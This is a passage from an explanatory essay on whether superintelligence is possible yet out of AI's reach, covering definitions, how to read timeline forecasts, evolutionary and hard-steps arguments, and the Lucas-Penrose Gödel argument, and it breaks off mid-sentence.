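# Whether superintelligence could be possible yet out of AI's reach, and who bears the burden of proof on timelines

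## What is being claimed: possible, reachable, and by when

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Most discussion today is about artificial intelligence (AI) reaching this level. Some people accept that such minds are possible but expect AI to get there very slowly, or never. Others expect it within a few years. Debates between the two camps soon turn to the burden of proof, meaning who must supply evidence, and how much, before others should accept or act on a claim.

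In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes the passage and restates it as a numbered argument so that philosophers can dispute each premise.

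The philosopher Nick Bostrom did the most to fix the modern meaning of "superintelligence". *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. Bostrom left open how it would be built, so a digital computer or cultured brain tissue could qualify. Companies and the scientific community do not qualify. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not single intellects, and they are worse than one person at many things, such as holding a conversation in real time. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* used much the same definition and brought the idea to a wide readership.

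People who predict different dates for superintelligence may have different machines in mind, because definitions vary in how far it must surpass humans. Chalmers requires a gap at least as large as the one between a mouse and the most intelligent human. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), requires a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time. The report limits the experts to 2010 technology, since otherwise they could win by inventing superintelligence and handing it the problem. A machine slightly better than the best human at everything might fail both tests.

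### AGI, HLMI and FAOL

Many of the dates in this debate are for an earlier milestone than superintelligence. The best-known such milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested the phrase as a book title in 2001, unaware that an earlier writer had already used it.

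Definitions of AGI vary. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists this definition alongside a press report that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed on a different test, at least $100 billion in profits. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard and measures AI with test batteries that psychologists use on people. Genewein and colleagues use the median human as the standard instead.

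The same machine can meet one of these definitions and fail another. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used several families of definition to assess the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on psychological testing, levels of capability or how efficiently a system picks up new skills, and it couldn't be judged under the economic ones without evidence that machines were replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so some of the results may be out of date, but the definitions still measure different things.

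Surveys of AI researchers use two terms, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", a wording that goes back to the 2016 survey published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). FAOL arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) told respondents to ignore work where being human is an advantage, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". FAOL therefore requires only that someone could build such machines, whether or not any employer buys them. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) miss this point in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research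 organisation RAND, where they describe FAOL as also requiring economic deployment.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a higher bar than most definitions of AGI because it covers every task, but a lower bar than superintelligence because machines need only be slightly better than human workers. HLMI and full automation of labour (FAOL) have similar definitions, yet the researchers' median dates for them were 2047 and 2116.

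AI systems in December 2026 are far more capable than the chatbots of 2023. In November, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. AI systems have also found thousands of previously unknown security holes in widely used software this year (Williams, 2026, *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, tracks these systems' time horizon, which is the length of task they can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. On certain software tasks, the time horizon at 50% success has doubled roughly every three to four months since 2024.

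### Four claims

A person who says "superintelligence is coming" or "superintelligence is a fantasy" may have any of four claims in mind.

- A: superintelligence is physically possible.
- B: people could build it as AI.
- C: someone will build it as AI.
- D: someone will build it as AI by a given date.

Each claim implies the ones above it, so nobody can coherently give a claim a higher probability than the one above it. Even an excellent argument for A may lend very little support to D with 2030 as the date, and refuting D for that date would not refute A. Bostrom (2014) separates these claims in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, where he writes that machines will one day have superhuman intelligence, though a catastrophe could come first, and that it is hard to predict how long this will take.

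Winikoff (2017), an information scientist at the University of Otago, doubts A. He argues that the existence of humans proves human-level intelligence is possible, but nothing proves that any higher level is. He compares growth in intelligence to the fall of a skydiver, who stops accelerating when air resistance imposes a terminal velocity. Computation also has limits, including the speed of light and problems that no computer can solve, or solve efficiently. These points are true, but a ceiling matters here only if it is close to human level. Winikoff offers no evidence that it is, and claims that nobody knows. Chalmers thinks human brains are unlikely to be near the physical limits.

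The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio took a middle position around 2022 in the essay *Superintelligence: Futurology vs. Science*. He was confident that people could build AI smarter than themselves, since brains are machines, and computers would have more memory and could lack some human biases. But he considered AI "wildly more intelligent" than humans far from certain. This counts as doubting A if superintelligence must be as far beyond the smartest human as that human is beyond a mouse, which is Chalmers's standard, but it may not under a weaker standard.

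The classic objections to B come from philosophy and mathematics. Chalmers lists J. R. Lucas, who argued from Gödel's theorem (a result about the limits of formal systems in logic) that humans are more sophisticated than any machine, and Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose, who argued that no computational machine could emulate human thought. Someone who accepts one of these arguments can still grant A, because Bostrom's definition allows a superintelligence to be made of living tissue. Chalmers also lists John Searle and Ned Block, who argued that a perfect emulation of a brain might still have no mind. Their view is compatible with B, which concerns only what a system can do.

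Any barrier, meaning a named reason why AI would stop short of superintelligence, needs sorting in the same way. If no effort could overcome it, it holds in principle and counts against B. A barrier that only takes time or resources to overcome is practical. It leaves B intact but counts against D, and perhaps against C if it takes so much that nobody ever commits the time or resources.

C can fail even if B is true. Chalmers uses the term "defeaters" for anything that stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to create further intelligence. He lists disaster, disinclination and active prevention. A nuclear war could set technology back a long way, or people could decide that superintelligence was a bad idea and stop the research. Someone can therefore doubt C without having a low opinion of the technology. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety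 researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon and wants a pause for that reason.

Most of the current disagreement is about D. Williams describes a group of "responsible" sceptics, including the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who accept that AI is advancing fast and that no mysterious ingredient keeps machines from having human abilities. Williams judges that their best arguments show at most that believers in imminent superintelligence are wrong about speed and scale. Chalmers held a view close to D in 2010. He would have been surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

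| Position | A | B | C | D, for a near date | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence may have a ceiling not far above ours | doubts | doubts | doubts | doubts | Winikoff |
| Such minds are possible, but not as AI | grants | denies | denies | denies | someone who accepts Lucas's argument but would allow living tissue |
| AI could get there, but events or choices will stop it | grants | grants | doubts | doubts | someone who expects a lasting ban or a catastrophe |
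| AI will get there, but not for a long time | grants | grants | grants | denies | Chalmers in 2010, defeaters aside |

The claim that superintelligence will "never" arrive can rest on any of the first three rows, and each needs its own evidence. Proof that a ban would hold, for example, is not evidence about the limits of computers. The claim that it will arrive "slowly" belongs to the last row, and anyone who makes it has already conceded that superintelligence will eventually arrive.

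### How to read a timeline

In this field, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date when a stated level of AI arrives. Bostrom wrote in the online magazine Edge in 2009 that human-level AI might take a couple of decades, many decades or centuries. He said nobody could know which, so we should give each possibility some real probability.

Take an invented forecaster, Mara, who in 2026 gives an 80% chance that anyone ever builds superintelligence. She also has a view on when it would arrive if someone does. Multiplying the second set of numbers by 80% gives her chances all told:

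| By the end of | If someone ever builds it | All told |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% | 8% |
| 2040 | 40% | 32% |
| 2045 | 50% | 40% |
| 2050 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2100 | 90% | 72% |
| ever | 100% | 80% |

Overall, Mara's median is 2050, meaning she thinks superintelligence is as likely as not to arrive by then. She assigns ten percentage points to the five years from 2046 to 2050, or about two to 2050 itself, so it would be wrong to report that she "predicts superintelligence in 2050". She gives nearly one chance in three to arrival by 2040, and 28% to the century passing without it.

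Mara could just as honestly say that her median is 2045, if she is speaking of the middle column, where the forecast is conditional on the event ever happening. Now lower her 80% to 40% and leave the middle column alone. She now thinks that superintelligence will probably never exist. She no longer has a median date at all, because the right-hand column stops at 40%. And she still gives one chance in five to arrival by 2045. "Probably never" and "possibly quite soon" fit in one head without contradiction. (An average date would be no help to her. Any probability on "never", however small, leaves the average without a finite value.)

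Published figures often depend on a condition of this sort that is easy to miss. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve called a gamma distribution to them, and averaged the curves. A gamma curve always rises towards 100%, so it cannot represent the view that HLMI may never come. It can only approximate that view by assigning probability to very distant dates. For the HLMI question, Grace and colleagues also told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", which excludes some of Chalmers's defeaters.

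People can easily drop the probability when they retell a forecast, as happened with Good's. According to the quotation site organism.earth, Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. Chalmers summarizes this by saying that Good "predicts" one by 2000.

Another common mistake is to confuse the most likely year in a forecast with the median. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. Seven months later, they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. A long tail of late dates usually makes the median later than the most likely year.

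Several of the same forecasters have since brought their dates forward. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. That milestone falls short of superintelligence, and the forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Anyone who thinks governments or companies might impose one would need to lower the probability of arrival in 2027 before comparing it with a forecast that already allows for a slowdown.

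## Whether one can consistently grant superintelligence and deny it to AI

A person can consistently say that superintelligence is possible but that AI will never reach it, as long as some other way of making a superintelligent mind exists, even if only in principle. "Superintelligence" describes what a mind can do, and AI is one way of making such a mind. It is harder to say what else a person has to believe to hold this position.

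### Routes other than AI

*Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book, lists the book's five routes to superintelligence: AI, emulation of a whole brain on a computer, enhancement of biological brains, brain-computer interfaces, and networks of people.

One way to enhance brains would be genetic selection. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New Paper* (2013) summarises an analysis by Carl Shulman and Bostrom of parents using in vitro fertilisation to select embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom expected significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years. Very large effects would need a second technology that turns stem cells into eggs and sperm, so that a laboratory could run through several generations of embryos in a fraction of the time one child takes to grow up. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo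 selection* estimates that this could in theory raise a heritable trait by several standard deviations. The main obstacle is producing the eggs and sperm.

Simple embryo selection for intelligence is already on sale. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reported that Nucleus's genetic model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos, and that other organisations question its accuracy. Even if the projection is right, the difference is about one standard deviation, so the chosen child might be brighter than its siblings would have been but would be far from superintelligent.

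*SRG 4*, from the same reading group, reports Bostrom's view that genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived. Even that could fall short of superintelligence. A commenter there pointed out that a person with much greater general ability than the mathematician John von Neumann would still lack the time and memory to become an expert in every field.

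Bostrom thought brain-computer interfaces were unlikely to produce superintelligence because implants carry health risks, our existing ways of getting information in and out of the brain are hard to improve on, and the brain probably has other bottlenecks. He was more open to networks of people. His 1998 definition excluded companies and the scientific community, but the 2014 book allows that a large, well-connected system of people might become superintelligent.

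The economist Robin Hanson went further and argued that ordinary progress would lead to superintelligence without AI. IQ scores rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century (the Flynn effect), and culture develops too. In a reply to critics of his 2010 paper, Chalmers argued that three centuries at that rate would add only 90 points, far less than the gap between a mouse and a human.

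Evolution on another planet could also have produced minds far beyond ours. Nobody has evidence of any, but a single example would prove that superintelligence is possible, even if nobody had built an AI.

These alternatives help the sceptic less than one might expect. Bostrom argued that enhancing people would bring superintelligent machines sooner, since smarter people would make faster progress in computer science. A sceptic who grants that genetics could produce people far cleverer than today's best computer scientists must therefore also claim that those people couldn't or wouldn't build superintelligent AI. Brain implants also raise a problem of definition, because Chalmers counts a sufficiently intelligent person with implants as AI.

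### Whether a brain emulation counts as AI

Bostrom describes how a brain could be emulated. Technicians would freeze or vitrify the brain, slice it thinly and put the slices under microscopes. Software would map the connections between neurons, combine the map with models of how each type of neuron works, and run the result on a large computer. This would take very sophisticated technology but no deep new theory of intelligence.

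Bostrom lists emulation and AI separately among his five routes to superintelligence, while Chalmers counts an emulation as AI. On Bostrom's list, a sceptic about AI can therefore consistently say that no program will ever be superintelligent unless it starts as a copy of a human brain. This claim is much weaker than it sounds, because it allows computers to run superintelligent minds. On Chalmers's usage, the sceptic must deny that a computer will ever run a working copy of a brain, or maintain that such copies will always stay near human level.

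There is some reason to think that brain emulations would stay near human level. Chalmers concedes that, past a certain point, emulating a brain more accurately doesn't make it more intelligent. But people could run the emulation faster, run many copies together, or modify it. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, and thinks it would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs. This example is extreme because it requires a speed-up of about 160 million times, but a thousandfold speed-up would still fit five years of work into about two days.

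Bostrom also doubts that emulation and AI would stay separate for long. He expects that programmers would learn enough from efforts to copy brains to build brain-inspired AI before anyone completed a good emulation.

### The argument from physical minds to AI

The case against "possible, but never as AI" has four premises:

1. The brain is a physical system.
2. A computer could reproduce whatever in the brain matters for intelligence.
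3. Human ability is not a ceiling.
4. Nothing permanently prevents people from finding a design that works.

If all four are true, people could build superintelligence as AI, so anyone who denies this has to reject at least one of them.

Chalmers's 2010 paper is a careful version of the argument. It goes in stages, from "AI" (at least as intelligent as an average human) to "AI+" (more intelligent than the most intelligent human) to "AI++" (superintelligence). The paper defines these terms, though the blog Rationally Speaking (2009) had complained that Chalmers refused to define them in a talk. He sets generous time limits of centuries for AI and decades for each later stage, and makes every stage conditional on no defeaters getting in the way.

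Chalmers's main argument for human-level AI is that the brain is a machine, people will be able to emulate it, and the emulation would be AI. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so the argument doesn't depend on whether the emulation would be conscious.

**The brain is a physical system.** Every other organ appears to be a set of parts that interact according to physical laws, and the evidence so far suggests that the brain is too. Someone who rejects this premise has to posit a nonphysical process that changes what neurons do. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism, the view that consciousness is not physical, but he sees little evidence for this strong form. One can consistently hold that living people, including genetically enhanced ones, have this process and machines do not. But a defender of that position must explain why the process arises in every human embryo and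 why nobody could ever produce it artificially.

**A computer could reproduce what matters.** The physicist David Deutsch defended this premise in a 2012 essay on the Oxford Martin School's site, arguing that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate anything physical objects do, in as much detail as one likes. Scientific American's *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing* describes this as a principle that one can imagine deducing from the laws of physics, so it is well motivated but not beyond question.

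The writer Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, objects to the words "given enough time and memory" because no real computer has unlimited amounts of either, and a mind that needs a century to answer a question is no use. He concludes that only something very like brain tissue could think in a very human way in real time, and that making such tissue would be so expensive that one might as well make a human in nine months.

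Kelly gives no figures, but Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate that simulating one neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second with an extremely simple model and 1.2 million with an electrically realistic one. More detailed models need a thousand to ten thousand times more than that. A human brain has somewhat under 10¹¹ neurons, so simulating all of them would take roughly 10¹⁴ operations per second with the simple model, 10¹⁷ with the realistic one, and 10²⁰ to 10²¹ with the most detailed. The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10¹⁶. Kelly's objection is therefore serious only if intelligence depends on fine detail inside neurons, and even then the barrier is practical. The objection also concerns human-like thought, and a superintelligence need not think like a human.

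Lucas and Penrose, by contrast, argue that a computer cannot match the human mind, even in principle. Chalmers replies that an AI need not be an ordinary computer. If brains use some exotic physical process, engineers could try to build devices that use it too. So the sceptic must show both that the brain does something no computer can do and that nothing people could ever build would do it.

### Whether anything is "above" human intelligence

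People who grant that superintelligence is possible accept that minds can exceed human ability. They can still say that machines have a lower limit than brains, but they need a reason, and the most likely reasons are those just discussed. Kelly and Winikoff question whether superintelligence is possible for any kind of mind.

Kelly argues that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human can do. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. Kelly therefore expects AI to be different from us, with some abilities beyond ours and others below.

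Superintelligence doesn't require a single scale of intelligence, though he is right that there may not be one. Suppose we score three abilities. A person gets 5, 5 and 5, a squirrel gets 1, 1 and 9, and a machine gets 8, 7 and 6. We can't rank the person against the squirrel without deciding how much each ability matters. But the machine beats the person on all three, so it ranks higher whatever weights we choose. Bostrom's definition relies on the same kind of comparison, since it requires a system to greatly exceed humans in virtually all domains, which allows for a few exceptions.

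Kelly's argument about trade-offs is better. He argues that engineers cannot optimise everything at once, so a machine that does everything will lose to specialised ones. He writes that industrial machines as a class outdo the human body at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. This is a good reason to expect AI to be uneven, with some abilities arriving long after others. But a superintelligence only has to beat humans, not specialised machines. It could also contain specialised programs and pass each task to the right one. Kelly would need to show that the trade-offs would stop a machine from overtaking us, and he doesn't.

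In any case, his objection cannot support the view that superintelligence is possible but AI will never reach it, because if "smarter than humans" is meaningless, it is also meaningless when applied to enhanced people and aliens.

Chalmers also gives a version of his argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It needs one ability that can be used to build systems with more of that ability, as when a good programmer writes a system that programs even better. It also needs a link from that ability to something else we care about, such as scientific reasoning, so that a large enough gain in programming brings a gain in science. Chalmers calls the strength of such links an open question, and finds the link more plausible for science than for happiness.

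That leaves the possibility that humans are near the limit. Kelly points out that no physical quantity we know of is infinite, and asks what evidence we have "that the limit is not us". In *Superintelligence: Futurology vs. Science*, Bengio says there is no reason to believe people can't build AI at least as smart as themselves. This doesn't answer Kelly's question, because it is about matching humans rather than exceeding them. Bengio agrees with Winikoff that the upper limit is unknown. But biology gives some reason to think it isn't close to us.

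Shulman and Bostrom note that greater intelligence often has biological drawbacks, such as higher energy use and slower maturation, which can outweigh its benefits. These drawbacks could have stopped brains from becoming more capable even if far greater intelligence was possible. A computer that draws power from a grid doesn't face the same drawbacks. Chalmers admits that he has no knockdown argument that AI++, meaning AI as far above us as we are above mice, is possible, and I. J. Good's older argument isn't one either. The case for machines clearly smarter than us is stronger than the case for AI++.

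### Whether people can find the design

A sceptic can accept that a superintelligent machine is possible and still say that nobody will ever work out how to make one. Chalmers lists four ways to try for human-level AI: writing the program by hand, which he doubts will work; running a learning algorithm in the right environment; evolving programs through variation and selection; and emulating a brain. For the sceptic to be right, all four must fail. Emulation is especially hard for the sceptic to dismiss because it doesn't require anyone to understand the design.

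Chalmers conceded in 2010 that every path had proved surprisingly hard, and that failed predictions should make us less confident. The learning path has since gone much further than the others. In 2012 Deutsch wrote that thinking of an AGI as a machine that turns experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas was like treating infectious disease by balancing the body's humours. Developers have since trained AI on vast amounts of data and with rewards, and the resulting systems do original mathematics. Deutsch might reply that this is still not AGI, but his claim that the field has made no progress whatever no longer holds.

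Chalmers's argument that AI can go beyond human level relies on an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction makes human-level minds but isn't obviously extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Learning algorithms probably are extendible, because people can improve them or run them for longer. Chalmers can't rule out that our ability to create intelligence runs out at exactly human level, but he sees little reason to expect such a coincidence.

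The last stage, from AI+ to superintelligence, is the least secure. It depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the one before, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gains are 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and keep halving, intelligence levels off about 21% above where it started. Both results also depend on a sensible measure of intelligence, since a different scale could turn one pattern into the other.

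A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences used a parody to show a weak point in Good's argument. A "superteacher" could teach even better teachers, and so on, so there should be a "teaching explosion". Presumably there won't be, because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and pupils' brains have limits. Anyone who relies on Good's argument has to show that designing AI is different. Chalmers thinks it may be, since small differences between human designers seem to produce very large differences in what they design. Even if returns diminish, the speed and number of AI systems might make up for much of the loss.

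### Evolution and luck

Evolution gives another reason to think that people can find the design. It produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects showed to be possible before humans managed it.

Shulman and Bostrom found a gap in this argument. Suppose intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Anyone who wonders how hard it was would still live on a planet where it appeared. Because of this observation selection effect, we would find that intelligence had evolved on our planet whether that was easy or almost impossible, so we may learn nothing from our existence about how hard it was.

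How much this matters depends on an unsettled question about probability, which they illustrate with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random pick from everyone who exists. Heads puts everybody in the first ten rooms and tails puts only one person in a hundred there, so the probability of heads is 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption, you also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. This makes tails a hundred times likelier than heads before you learn your room number, and learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms brings the odds back to even.

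The self-indication assumption, if we accept it, strongly supports the evolution argument. There would be vastly more observers like us if intelligence evolved easily, so we should be almost certain that evolving it is not extraordinarily hard. But the same reasoning would make us certain that infinitely many observers like us exist, as long as we initially gave that any probability above zero. Many people will not want to draw such strong conclusions from so little evidence.

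If we rely on self-sampling alone, we need evidence that the selection effect doesn't distort. We had to find intelligence among our own ancestors, but not in other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows and elephants became clever on separate branches too. This suggests that evolving a fairly capable brain from a primitive nervous system wasn't extremely hard. It doesn't rule out extraordinary luck in the origin of neurons, or in the step from crow-level to human-level intelligence.

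Timing provides another clue. If people have one hour to pick several locks by trial and error, those who succeed will have spent about the same time on each very hard lock, and will have about that much time left over. Likewise, if evolution had to pass several "hard steps", each expected to take longer than Earth remains habitable, the time left over should be about as long as the usual gap between steps. Earth probably has around a billion habitable years left, which is too long for there to have been many hard steps. With seven, only 21% of the planets that evolve intelligence would do so as early as Earth did. The model also implies that probably at most one hard step happened in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

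That one step could still be a problem, because it is the one AI developers would have to repeat, whereas they don't need to reinvent the complex cell. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, compared eight published lists of proposed hard steps and found the origin of *Homo sapiens* on all of them. But they doubt that there were any hard steps. They propose instead that humans appeared late because Earth's surface took billions of years to become suitable for complex life. If so, we can infer little from evolution's slowness about how hard intelligence is to design. They don't claim to have disproved the older model, and *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* defends it as the simplest explanation of why we see no alien civilisations.

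Shulman and Bostrom also examined a more literal version of the argument, in which people rerun evolution on a computer. They estimated that simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. At the rate computers were improving, a century of progress would barely reach the bottom of that range. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, but it is unclear whether this would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

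The evolution argument supports only a modest conclusion. The evidence counts against many ways in which intelligence could have been extremely hard to evolve, so it should raise our confidence that people can build human-level AI. But it can't show that they will do so soon, and it needs a separate argument that engineers can do what evolution did. Chalmers accepted much of this and now gives the evolution argument a secondary role behind the argument from emulation.

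### "Never" and "slowly"

People might not build superintelligence even if they can. If anything prevents it, Chalmers thinks it will most likely be a decision by people, or by the AI systems themselves, not to create smarter successors. He doubts that a ban would last indefinitely. When he discussed the matter at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the US government wouldn't prevent such AI, for fear that a foreign power would build it first. A war or shortage of resources could also halt progress, but it would prevent superintelligence permanently only if people never recovered and tried again.

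The main logical difference between "never" and "slowly" is that "never" requires a barrier, or a succession of barriers, that permanently blocks every route, while "slowly" requires only a low rate of progress. All four premises can be true even if the work takes three centuries.

Suppose that in any year when superintelligence doesn't yet exist, there is a 1% chance that someone builds it. The chance that nobody has built it after a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. After five centuries it is below 1%. Any fixed yearly chance above zero, however small, eventually brings this probability toward zero. "Never" keeps a substantial probability only if the yearly chance falls fast enough that the sum of all future yearly chances is finite. For example, if the yearly chance starts at 1% and shrinks by 2% of its value each year, the sum is 0.5 and the probability of "never" is about 61%. So someone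 who thinks "never" is likely needs a reason, beyond slow progress so far, to think the yearly chance is zero or will fall that fast.

Deutsch, for example, called AGI inevitable but very hard, with no sign that it was imminent, in a talk that Siskin summarises in *Knowledge Creation and AI*. In his 2012 essay, he wrote that a single idea might be all that is missing, though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever. Nobody can say when such an idea will arrive, so even Deutsch's low opinion of the field didn't commit him to a late date.

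## Arguments that no computer could get there

Several thinkers have tried to prove that no computer could ever match the human mind. A successful proof would be a stronger reason than slow progress to conclude that AI will never get there. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory* (2026), Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, sorts arguments against language models by what skeptics deny. Some deny that any computer could do what people do. Some accept that a computer could, but hold that it would need an impossible amount of time. Others accept that a good enough program exists but deny that a machine could learn it from a feasible amount of data. Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of the arguments are really about learning, even when they sound more sweeping.

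### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a theorem about formal systems. A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them, where the rules are exact enough for a machine to apply. Suppose a system can handle simple arithmetic and is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence in the system's own language that amounts to "this system cannot prove this sentence". If the system did prove it, the system would contradict itself. So a consistent system can't prove the sentence, which makes the sentence true.

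In *Minds, machines and Gödel*, the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961) used Gödel's theorem to argue that no machine can be a complete model of the mind. He held that a machine is a formal system in physical form, so for any consistent machine that can do arithmetic, there is a formula that the machine cannot produce as true but that we can see to be true. Lucas was responding to Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, and could have used a simpler theorem of Turing's that applies to computers directly. In a retrospect on the original paper, also titled *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) explained that he preferred Gödel's theorem because it raises questions about truth.

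According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, if Lucas is right, nobody could build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as humans, even in principle. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument further in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes a summary of his version, which goes roughly like this:

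1. Suppose that some formal system F captures all my powers of reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F.
3. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. But by Gödel's theorem F′ cannot prove that sentence. I know something that F′ can't establish, so F did not capture my reasoning after all.

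Critics usually attack the second step. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. The system can prove this conditional too. It can't prove its own consistency, so a person can outdo it only by knowing that it is consistent. We have good grounds to think that elementary arithmetic is consistent. But nobody has written down the system F that supposedly captures a whole human mind, let alone checked it for contradictions, and clever people do reason inconsistently. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic before Bertrand Russell pointed out in 1902 that it contained a contradiction.

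The argument works only if people can rely on informal confidence in their own consistency while machines must prove theirs. A defender might say that we don't need proof, since we can be fairly confident that our careful mathematical reasoning is consistent. That may be so, but a machine could be fairly confident of its own consistency in the same way, and could assert its Gödel sentence on that basis.

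The philosopher C. H. Whiteley parodied Lucas's argument in 1962 with a sentence along the lines of "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can see that it is true and consistently say so, but nobody concludes that the rest of us have a kind of mind that Lucas lacks.

Gödel argued more cautiously in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are mathematical problems that no human could ever solve. Lucas and Penrose need a reason to reject the second possibility. Lucas reported that almost every mathematical logician he had asked admitted to similar thoughts, but according to the encyclopedia entry *Penrose–Lucas argument*, most scholars now reject the argument.

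### What the proofs of 2026 show about Penrose

The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician found with Claude in November 2026, doesn't refute Penrose's argument, which concerns truths that the machine's formal system cannot prove. A proof that a computer can check is a derivation in a formal system, and Penrose's argument is compatible with machines finding such derivations. A program that listed every possible derivation in order of length would eventually reach any given proof, though it might take longer than the age of the universe.

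The proof does count against a looser idea that readers may take from Penrose, that finding deep mathematics requires a kind of insight no computer has. There are far too many derivations for Claude to have found its part by listing them, so it must have searched selectively, which is much of what we mean by mathematical insight. Someone could still credit the human partner with the insight that mattered. That reply gets weaker as machines do more of the work on their own, but it isn't absurd for a single joint result.

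More theorems would not settle Penrose's original claim, because the disputed part is about people. Everybody agrees that any consistent machine has a Gödel sentence it can't prove. Penrose has to show that humans don't share this limit. To do that, he would need somebody to identify the formal system that matches a person's reasoning, and then observe that person recognize the truth of a sentence the system can't prove.

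### The learning theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists, make the most technical of the recent arguments in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation, which implies that a program that behaves like a human exists. But they claim to prove that nobody can find it by machine learning without an astronomical amount of resources.

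They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, with much better conditions than any real company has. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, each consisting of a situation *s* and something a human might do in it. The examples contain no errors. She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet, and the only limit on her program is that it must fit in her computer's memory. Her task is to find an algorithm *A* that satisfies

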